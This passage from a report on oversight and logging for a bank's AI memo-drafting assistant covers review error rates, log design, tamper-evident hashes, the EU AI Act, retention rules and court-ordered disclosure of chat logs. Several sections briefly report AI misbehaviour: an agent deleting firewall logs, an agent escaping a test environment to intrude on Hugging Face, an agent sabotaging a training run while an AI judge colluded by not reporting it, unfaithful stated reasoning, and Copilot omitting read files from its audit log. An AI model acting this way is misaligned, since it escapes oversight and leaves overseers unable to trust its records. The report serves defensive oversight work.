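The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. In the student experiment, a majority vote among several people raised the miss rate when cancerous cells were rare, because most individuals had missed them. The bank can avoid this by letting either reader reject a memo. It could also copy the Swedish trial and send only the riskiest memos to a second reader. If the 200 riskiest memos contained half of the remaining errors (these figures are also invented), reading them would take 150 hours and catch six flawed memos, or 25 hours per flawed memo caught.

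**Ratings from other models.** In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other kinds of language model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result does not show which of the two cues helped.

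For memos, the danger is that a draft that leaves something out will get a favourable rating. The best single system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. All the systems together caught 93, and the other seven were all omissions. A rating would be less misleading if it covered only the claims in the draft and was labelled that way.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, responding to a US government consultation, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. People who see many requests get used to approving them. Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. These companies know their products, but they benefit from selling agents that interrupt users less. The bank requires a signature on every memo, so it cannot drop most reviews, but it can limit how many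 memos each reviewer receives a day.

### Time and skill

Checking can use up much of the time that drafting saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research using 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing their own. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Lijo calculates from OpenAI's figures for a set of professional tasks that review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if every draft is perfect. A bank that counts only drafting time will overestimate the saving and may then assign too few people to review.

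Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their checks useful. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study covered months rather than years, and it was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

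The same problem could develop more slowly among memo reviewers. Those who used to write memos themselves know where family loans and hidden partners tend to appear in the documents, but their successors may have only ever corrected drafts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. At Bank of Singapore a memo used to take ten days, so even one unassisted memo per person each year would be expensive. Comparing that memo with the assistant's draft for the same client would partly make up for this by showing what the assistant had left out.

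## What a structured log must record

Reviewers at the hypothetical bank pass 20 flawed memos a month. When someone discovers one, staff have to find out how the error happened and whether other memos have the same problem. They need to know who asked for the memo and in what words, what the assistant read, which model and standing instructions produced the draft, what the reviewers changed and who approved the result. The log needs at least one field for each of these.

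### One complete record

The record below is for the client who sold her share of a printing company. All of its values are invented.

| What staff need to know | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which memo this is | Request identifier | R-40412 |
| Who asked, and when | User | Relationship manager RM-114 |
| | Time | 2026-11-03T10:14:07+08:00 |
| What she asked for | Prompt | Draft the source-of-wealth memo for this case. |
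| What produced the draft | Model version | drafter-4.1 |
| | Version of standing instructions | 23 |
| What the assistant could have read | Documents in the case | D-31 to D-38 |
| What it did read | Sources and their versions | D-31 sale contract, version 1; D-32 tax return, version 1; D-35 property valuation, version 2 |
| What it wrote | Output | Full text of draft M-1, including "She received $2.5 million from the sale (D-31)" |
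| What people changed | Reviewers' edits | Manager reworded one sentence, which produced M-2; compliance reviewer changed nothing |
| What they checked | Documents opened | Manager, none; compliance reviewer, D-35 |
| What they decided | Decision | CR-07, compliance reviewer, approved M-2 at 2026-11-05T16:40:52+08:00 |

The software writes this record in stages, because the draft, the edits and the approval happen on different days. Each stage adds a new entry with the same request identifier, without changing earlier ones.

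The list of documents in the case helps staff investigate omissions. Suppose a memo leaves out the brother's loan. If the loan agreement was not in the case on 3 November, the assistant could not have read it. If it was in the case but not among the sources, the search missed it. If it was among the sources, the model had the agreement and left it out. If the log recorded only the sources, staff could not tell whether the agreement was absent from the case or the search had missed it.

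### Tracing a wrong figure

In January a colleague notices that the sale contract on file gives the client $2 million, while the approved memo gives her $2.5 million. She looks up the record and works backwards:

1. The compliance reviewer approved M-2, which contains the wrong figure.
2. Neither person edited the figure, so it came from the assistant's draft.
3. The draft cites document D-31, and the assistant read version 1 of it.
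4. The document store still has version 1, an unsigned draft of the contract that gives the client $2.5 million. She uploaded the signed contract as version 2 on 4 November, the day after the assistant wrote the memo and the day before the approval.

The model copied its source correctly. The mistake was missed because nobody checked the memo against the new contract. The bank can prevent a repeat by warning reviewers when a source has changed since the draft, and it can search the log for every other memo approved after a newer version of a source arrived.

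Suppose the log identifies the contract as D-31 but gives no version. The colleague opens D-31 and sees $2 million in the signed contract. The model may have misread the contract, the search may have picked up an old copy, or the client may have replaced the file later. The bank cannot tell which from the log. It would probably blame the model and revise instructions that were not at fault, and the same kind of error could happen again when another client replaced a document. The bank would also have no quick way to find the other affected memos.

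In one of IMDA's case studies, a development team found that its agent tended to produce inaccurate output when the knowledge base held several versions of a document, some of them expired. The team added version numbers and expiry dates to the documents so that ordinary software could select the current ones.

A version number is useful only while the store keeps old versions. The log can also hold a hash of each file, a short code computed from its content. If the client still has her unsigned contract, staff can use the hash to check whether it is the file the assistant read, but they cannot recreate a deleted file from its hash.

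### Chat transcripts and security audit logs

A chat transcript contains what the user and the assistant wrote to each other. It would show the colleague the request and the $2.5 million, but usually not the standing instructions, the version of the contract or the approval. A security audit log records who accessed which system or file, and when. It would show her that the assistant opened D-31 at 10:14 for a particular manager, but not what it then wrote.

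A structured log connects the two and adds the human decision. The records can stay in separate systems, as long as the same request identifier appears in each and staff can follow it from one to the next.

The draft international standard on AI system logging uses "AI system log" for structured data, free text and screenshots. When a vendor advertises logging, the buyer should ask which of these the vendor means.

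### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, and IMDA suggests using it to trace an agent's steps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for systems built on generative AI. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call.

Every span for a model call must record the operation, the provider and, if available, the name of the requested model. Recording the name of the model that responded is only recommended, but the bank should do it because a request for "gpt-4" may return a response from "gpt-4-0613".

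By default, software that follows the conventions should not record the instructions, the user's messages or the model's output, because these are often long and sensitive. Recording the list of retrieved documents is also optional. A bank that kept these defaults could see that a model answered at 10:14 and how much text it processed, but not the text itself. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

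If the software records retrieved documents, it should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each. The conventions do not specify a document version, and their fields for model calls, retrieval and tools include none for a reviewer's edits or approval. The bank would have to add these itself.

The bank would also have to turn off sampling. Monitoring systems often keep only some spans to save storage, which is fine for measuring speed. If the bank kept one in ten, it would have records for about 100 of its 1,000 monthly memos.

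OpenTelemetry's conventions still have "Development" status, so their field names may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to their new, separate repository. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Products that adopted an early version should keep using it by default, so two products that both follow OpenTelemetry may name the same field differently.

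### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard for logging in all kinds of AI systems. Under *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft circulated by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, an organisation identifies which events could matter for managing the system's risks and records them. These events may come from ordinary operation (a user's request, a software error), automated monitoring (a sign that the model's performance is drifting) or human oversight.

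The draft also requires technical documentation. Among other things, the organisation must justify its choice of events, explain how accurate the timestamps are and specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because storage is full. For the memo assistant, the safest option is to stop drafting until logging works again, since the memos are not urgent.

According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a reason to include source versions from the start, because the bank cannot add them to old records later.

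The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is close to completion. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and a listing of the standard still shows it at that stage. CEN-CENELEC gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition.

A second standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the EU's AI Act. In June it was at the earlier enquiry stage, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of that draft. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system following it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Until then, a vendor's claim to follow either standard refers to a draft and has no such legal effect.

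### Protecting the log from changes

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs it describes can rewrite it. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

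At the bank, ordinary software should write the log through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The log should not rely on the model's own list of its sources, which may be wrong. The document store can also log each file it releases. If a file appears in the store's log but not in the assistant's, staff know the assistant's log is incomplete.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, also argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. He is mainly concerned with systems that act, and writes that a harmless drafting assistant does not need the same controls as an agent that can alter records. But a source-of-wealth memo can affect whether a client gets an account, so drafting one is not quite harmless, and setting up a separate system account to write the log takes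 little effort.

### Chained hashes

An administrator with full access to the log could still alter it. Chained hashes make such changes detectable. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of (3 × the previous hash + the entry), starting from a previous hash of 0. Suppose someone later changes the first entry from 25 to 20.

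| Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 15 | 40 | 00 |
| 12 | 57 | 12 | 12 |

The change alters every later hash, so the last one is 12 instead of 57. Anyone who recorded the 57 can tell that the log has changed, even without a copy of the log. It would be easy to find other entries that also give a final hash of 57 in the toy version, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

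The outside copy is essential because someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes, making the forged chain consistent. The bank could send the latest hash every evening to its external auditor, who keeps it out of the bank's administrators' reach. An administrator could still alter entries made since the last hash was sent, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

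If the recomputed hash matches the auditor's copy, the entries up to that point have the same content and order as when the bank sent the hash. The match does not prove that the entries were correct or that the log is complete. If the software recorded the wrong version of a contract, the chain preserves that error, and an event that the software never recorded leaves no break in the chain. The bank also needs a backup, because the auditor's hash cannot restore a deleted log.

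### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In 2025 the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot omitted information, and a chain would not have revealed the omission. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed it on 4 July. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the log normally named any file that Copilot had summarised. When a user asked Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary, Copilot still read the file, but the log did not name it.

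Korman discovered by accident that the log entries were unreliable, while trying to produce some to test one of Pistachio's own products, so other users had probably caused the same gap by accident. A dishonest employee could also have caused it on purpose, for example to read confidential files before joining a competitor.

He reported the fault to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings from the following day. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. It also told him that it had no plans to inform customers, because it would install the fix on its own servers and they had nothing to do. But a customer who has to prove who read a file needs to know that some log entries may be missing, and the fix does not restore old ones.

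heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had known about the problem for months. About six weeks passed between Korman's report and the fix. However, Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the fault a year before him.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, although nobody had reported direct harm. It overstates the fault by saying it allowed unauthorised access, since Copilot could still read only what the user had permission to read. The fault was in how that access was logged.

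Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix. The author asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record included the files. This was only one test, but it used the kind of request that had previously left files out of the record.

Korman does not identify the cause. The pattern suggests that the software took its list of files from the references in the answer instead of from the reads themselves. If so, an entry written by the document store would have been more reliable, because the store has to release the file whether or not the answer mentions it.

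### What Microsoft's audit record holds now

According to Microsoft, a Copilot audit record shows who used Copilot, when and where, with references to the files, sites and other resources Copilot accessed. Microsoft also lists fields that identify the conversation and its messages.

The text of the conversation is stored separately from the audit event. Office 365 IT Pros found it in a compliance record in the user's mailbox, partly encoded but easy to decode. Another Microsoft tool "attempts to retrieve" the text for an audit event.

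Staff would therefore have to combine at least two records to trace a wrong figure in a Copilot draft. They might be able to work out which version of a source Copilot used by comparing the time of the request with the file's version history, if the old version still exists. The bank itself would have to log a compliance reviewer's decision, which is a separate event in its own case system.

Logging can also fail again after a fix. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to agents' authentication and logging. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again not being logged consistently. Without those entries, a customer may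 not notice that someone has turned off an agent's logging.

The bank should therefore test the log as it tests for leaks. Each day an automated test could send the assistant several differently worded requests to summarize a planted document and check that the log records the document every time.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Three provisions of the AI Act deal with logs. They apply only to high-risk systems.

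| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

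Other laws can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records EU financial services law already requires.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which fields serve the purposes in Article 12. A provider could conclude that source versions are unnecessary, so a customer who wants them logged should ask for that in the contract.

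The deployer's duty applies only to logs "under its control", so it covers little if a vendor runs the assistant and holds all the logs. After a mistake, the bank would depend on the vendor for evidence, so the contract should give the bank access to the logs.

These duties start on the same dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. They will probably not apply to a memo assistant that the bank uses only to prevent money laundering.

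### What a log cannot explain

A complete record shows the model's input and output, but not why the model produced that output. Some systems also log the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which can provide clues to the cause. IMDA describes how Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it had received. Developers could use this reasoning to write more specific instructions.

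However, the stated reasoning may not be what caused the output. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but an experiment is still stronger evidence than the model's own account. To check whether the $2.5 million came from the unsigned contract, the bank could remove the contract from the input, rerun the request and see whether the figure disappears.

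The log must keep the draft itself, because staff cannot count on generating it again. A model can produce different text from the same prompt, which the Australian Signals Directorate guidance attributes to randomness in the model, differences in the rest of its input and changes in the surrounding systems. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, but describes repeating the seed as only "more likely" to give the same result. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model by the time staff try to rerun the prompt.

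Reruns are more useful for estimating how often an error occurs. If the error appears in 6 of 20 reruns before the bank changes the instructions and in none of 20 afterward, the change probably helped.

### Reading the log

A log that nobody reads until after a mistake can help explain the mistake but cannot prevent it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben. The reconstruction helped explain the intrusion but came too late to prevent the damage.

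Reading every log entry is impractical. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that logs of AI agents can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find what matters. IMDA recommends automatic alerts, with a response that depends on the risk. A person can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while serious ones may require stopping the system until someone has reviewed them.

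Fixed fields make such alerts easy to write. Every night, the hypothetical bank could search for:

- memos approved after a newer version of a source had arrived;
- approvals by reviewers who opened none of the client's documents;
- drafts that used a document from another client's case;
- records with an empty field.

If the log shows a document from another case, an access limit has failed, so the check for such documents should run immediately and stop the assistant if it finds one. The other checks can wait until the morning, provided nobody opens an account before then. The same log fields can be used to calculate how often reviewers override the assistant, but that rate is ambiguous without deliberately planted errors.

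IMDA also suggests using AI agents to monitor other agents. A model could read every record, but it may share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record of the agent's actions and declined to report them because it shared the objection. A fixed search would not have this bias, but it finds only the problems that somebody thought to look for, so a person should also read a few randomly chosen records in full each month.

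## Logs as a store of sensitive information

The log entry for the printing-company client contains a full draft about her finances. If the log also keeps the passages the assistant read, it contains parts of her tax return. At the hypothetical bank, only her relationship manager and the compliance staff can open her case file, but the engineers who maintain the assistant may be able to search the whole log. If the assistant writes one memo for each of the bank's 20,000 clients, at 1,000 a month, the log will cover all of them within 20 months. An engineer who can search it will then have access to information about 250 times as many clients as a manager, who can open 80 client files.

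### The duty to keep records and the duty to keep less

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and lets an organisation keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. But the same article also requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard to do without records. Anti-money-laundering rules in the EU, the UK and Singapore also generally require banks to keep the documents supporting their checks on a client for five years after the relationship ends.

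The conflict is smaller than it looks, because what a log needs to contain depends on its purpose. To show who approved a memo and what it was based on, the bank needs a name, a time and the versions of the documents, but not a second copy of the tax return. Prompts and drafts are harder cases because they may be the only evidence of how a mistake happened, but they are also full of personal details.

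Under the GDPR, a client can normally ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, including what an employee typed about her into an assistant. There are exceptions, for instance where the answer would reveal a report of suspicious transactions. Even so, if a manager asks an assistant to help make "a thin story about family money" sound convincing, the client might one day read that request.

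### A retention schedule for the memo assistant

The schedule below is for the hypothetical bank. The periods are invented, except that the first follows the five-year rule.

| Part of the log | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: user, times, model version, document versions and hashes, documents opened, decision | Five years after the client leaves | The bank may have to explain an approval for as long as it keeps the memo, and these fields contain few financial details |
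| Text of drafts and edits | Two years | The bank reviews each client's file every two years, which is when old errors are likely to surface |
| Text of prompts | One year | Engineers compare a year of requests when they revise the instructions; prompts can also contain careless remarks about clients |
| Source text copied into the model's input | 30 days | It helps diagnose scanning and search faults, and the document store has the originals |

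The bank needs a separate starting date for applicants it rejects, because they never become clients who can leave.

The wrong sale price from the earlier example was discovered two months after the assistant wrote the draft. By then the source text would be gone from the log, but staff could still see that the assistant had read version 1 of the contract, and could open that version in the document store. After three years the draft would be gone too. If the store still had the unsigned contract, staff could trace the approved memo to it, but could not tell whether the assistant or the manager had written the $2.5 million figure.

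Source text takes up most of the log. If each memo draws on 200 pages (another invented figure), a 30-day limit leaves about 200,000 copied pages in the log at any time, and a five-year limit would leave about 12 million.

The schedule also has to cover copies made for other purposes, such as the drafts that experts graded to calibrate a model judge. These copies are easy to forget because the team that made them usually doesn't run the log.

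### The ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

An organisation that expects a lawsuit has to suspend deletion of relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought their own cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in the conversations of millions of people who were not involved in the dispute.

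On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores.

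The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still hold the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers named.

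The publishers also sought a sample of older conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI offered to hand over only the conversations in the sample that involved the publishers, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. Stein gave less weight to users' privacy because they had disclosed the conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

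On 9 March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that she left the privacy safeguards for the parties to discuss in a confidential settlement conference.

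| What the court ordered | Records | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs due for deletion (May 2025) | All affected customers' chats; no public total | Ended for most new chats in September 2025; OpenAI still holds much of what it stored |
| Hand over a de-identified sample (upheld January 2026) | 20 million conversations | OpenAI supplied it in December 2025, and again in January with fewer redactions |
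| Hand over further de-identified logs (March 2026) | 88 million, in sets of 78 million and 10 million | In May OpenAI said the larger set had been open to inspection since April 2025 |

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and hidden its ability to search its logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations of concealment false (Darth Sahara, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, 2026). Judge Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for their arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. At the start of November, the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government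 included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The Enterprise exemption offers limited reassurance to a bank that uses someone else's model. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI told them it did not have possession, custody or control of Enterprise logs, so anyone who wanted a bank's prompts would seek them from the bank.

A structured log can at least keep a legal hold narrow. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content, though the publishers dispute that it lacked one. Four months later it had to preserve everything. If every log record has a case number, the bank can suspend deletion for one client and keep deleting other clients' records on schedule. This might not reduce what the bank has to hand over, since OpenAI's offer to filter the sample failed.

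The 88 million logs are also an example of forgotten copies. According to the publishers, OpenAI had collected the set of 78 million by June 2023 to test how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. A court wanted them even though they were outside the main log.

### Officials' prompts as public records

A public body may have to disclose prompts even if no one sues it. In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information that a public authority holds, whatever software produced it. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department refused the magazine's first request because the history mixed official and personal use, then released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request.

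The same year, the US public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used Washington State's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in Everett and Bellingham. The officials had used ChatGPT for emails to residents and policy documents, among other things. Both sets of prompts are now public, and a later retention rule cannot make them private again.

Structured logs make disclosure more likely because they are easier to search. A UK government department can refuse a freedom of information request if finding the information would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work at the rate set in the rules. Searching hundreds of staff accounts by hand could exceed that limit, but querying a structured log takes minutes. This is good for public scrutiny, and officials should know before they use the assistant that their prompts are more likely to be disclosed. The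 hypothetical bank is private, so these laws don't cover it, but its prompts could become public records if it sent them to a regulator, subject to the exemptions for confidential information.

### Whether AI conversations are privileged

A bank might hope that two protections in US law would cover its logs. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that lawyers and their agents prepare for litigation.

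Bradley Heppner, a company executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had also acted on his own initiative, so he was not seeking advice from counsel or working as counsel's agent. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

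Rakoff wrote that if counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an expert brought in by a lawyer, whose work can be privileged. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore rejects the view that any use of AI waives privilege, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat business tools with confidentiality terms differently. The wiki pairs *Heppner* with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted material as work product. Both are trial-court rulings and do not bind other courts.

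A private cloud would help the bank with confidentiality but not with the other requirements for privilege. A source-of-wealth memo is a business record written by a relationship manager, so its log is unlikely to be privileged whichever tool she used. Requests from the bank's lawyers are more likely to be privileged, and the lawyers should keep them in a separate log that identifies the legal matter for each one. A provider's retention settings would not have helped Heppner, because his documents were in his house.

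### Whether full logging drives staff to other tools

A relationship manager who doesn't understand a trust deed may not want to ask about it in a system her boss can read. She can ask a chatbot on her own phone instead. The bank then loses control of the client's data, and the requests that most needed monitoring are absent from a log meant to include everything.

In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. This doesn't show that logging was the reason. People also hide AI use because their employer has banned it or they want credit for the work.

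Studies of other kinds of monitoring have found both harms and benefits. Chase Thiel and colleagues told half of 200 US employees that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more, which the researchers attribute to a weaker sense of responsibility for their own conduct. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found a small increase in stress and no evidence that monitoring improves performance. But Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that identifiable theft fell by 22% and revenue rose after 392 restaurants installed software to detect theft by staff.

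None of these studies tested prompt logging. The restaurant software checked for one kind of misconduct, which may be why it worked, whereas a log of every question is closer to general surveillance. Logging probably pushes some staff towards other tools, and more of them if managers use the log to judge performance.

Regulators' guidance on monitoring also supports a narrow use. In guidance published in October 2023, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told employers to make workers aware of the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it, to choose the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose, and to assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. In a survey the regulator commissioned, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company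 €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers.

Some of the checks that make a log useful count as monitoring, such as a nightly search for reviewers who approved memos without opening a document. The bank can justify this search because it has a specific purpose and needs no prompt text, but the bank has to tell reviewers about the search. The bank should also promise not to rank managers by how many questions they ask.

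Without reading any prompts, the bank can check whether staff are avoiding the approved tool. Each month's 1,000 memos should have 1,000 matching requests in the log. If 40 have none, staff may have drafted them with another tool or written them by hand, and the first step is to ask what was wrong with the approved one.

### Designs that keep less

| Design | How it reduces exposure | What an investigation loses |
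|---|---|---|
| References instead of copies | The log names the document, version and page but holds no source text | Everything in the source, if the document store deletes that version |
| Redaction before storage | Software removes names, account numbers or other details | Whatever it removed, permanently, including details nobody expected to need |
| Separate keys | Engineers see metadata; reading text needs a key held by another team | Time, and all the text if someone loses the key |
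| Logged access | Each search of the log leaves its own record | Almost nothing, but it deters misuse without preventing it |

Logging references in place of document text has the fewest drawbacks for the protection it gives. Each reference should include the page or passage as well as the document, since a contract can run to 90 pages and staff need to know which ones the model received. Even a page reference leads to the original file, not to the text that the scanning software extracted from it. If the software misread a blurred "2" as a "7", the only proof may be in the extracted text, which is why the schedule keeps that text for 30 days.

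Redaction can remove the information that a log is needed for. OpenAI removed private details from the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with an AI tool it had modified for the purpose, and the tool made over 19 billion redactions. The judge calculated that this was more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". According to News Plaintiffs, even the second version hid many of their own names and web domains, which were among the things they needed to search for. A tool that removed sums of money from the memo log would delete the $2.5 million figure and make the error impossible to trace.

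Redaction can also remove too little. OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal that de-identified conversations still contain private details, even if these do not identify anyone. In a memo, such details often would identify the client. A woman who sold her share of a printing company in 2014, with two partners and a loan from her brother, is easy to recognise without her name. The bank could replace names with consistent codes so that staff can still follow one client through the log, but it should treat the result as personal data. Full redaction suits material that no investigation of a memo would need, such as passwords or medical bills a client uploaded by accident.

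The bank encrypts each client's text with a separate key and destroys that key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy of the text unreadable at once, including those in backups. The nightly checks on versions, opened documents and case numbers still work because they use only metadata. A court can order the bank to decrypt any text it still has the key for.

In a log with chained hashes, changing any entry alters every later hash. Text can still be deleted without breaking the chain if the entry contains only a hash of the text and the text itself is stored elsewhere. However, a hash of predictable text can reveal it. Someone who knows the wording of a draft except for a four-digit sum can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank keeps the value secret and deletes it with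 the text. Once both are deleted, nobody can check whether a copy of the draft found in an old email is genuine.

Anyone who opens log text should have to give a case number and a reason, and these should be recorded in a system that person cannot edit. Someone outside the engineering team then needs to read a sample of the reasons. Otherwise people will enter "debugging" for every search, and reviewers will not be able to tell an engineer who is fixing a fault from one who is looking up a neighbour's divorce settlement.

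## How the controls combine and when they stop being enough

Each of the four controls has gaps, so their combined protection depends on whether one covers what another misses. In the table, "prevents" means the control stops the harm from happening, "detects" means somebody learns of the problem in time to fix the cause, and "records" means the control only leaves evidence for later.

| Harm | Access limits | Tests | Sign-off | Log |
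|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes a client record | Prevent | Detect a wrong permission | No effect | Records |
| A colleague sees data she is not entitled to | Prevent, if her own permissions are right | Detect | Rarely detects | Records |
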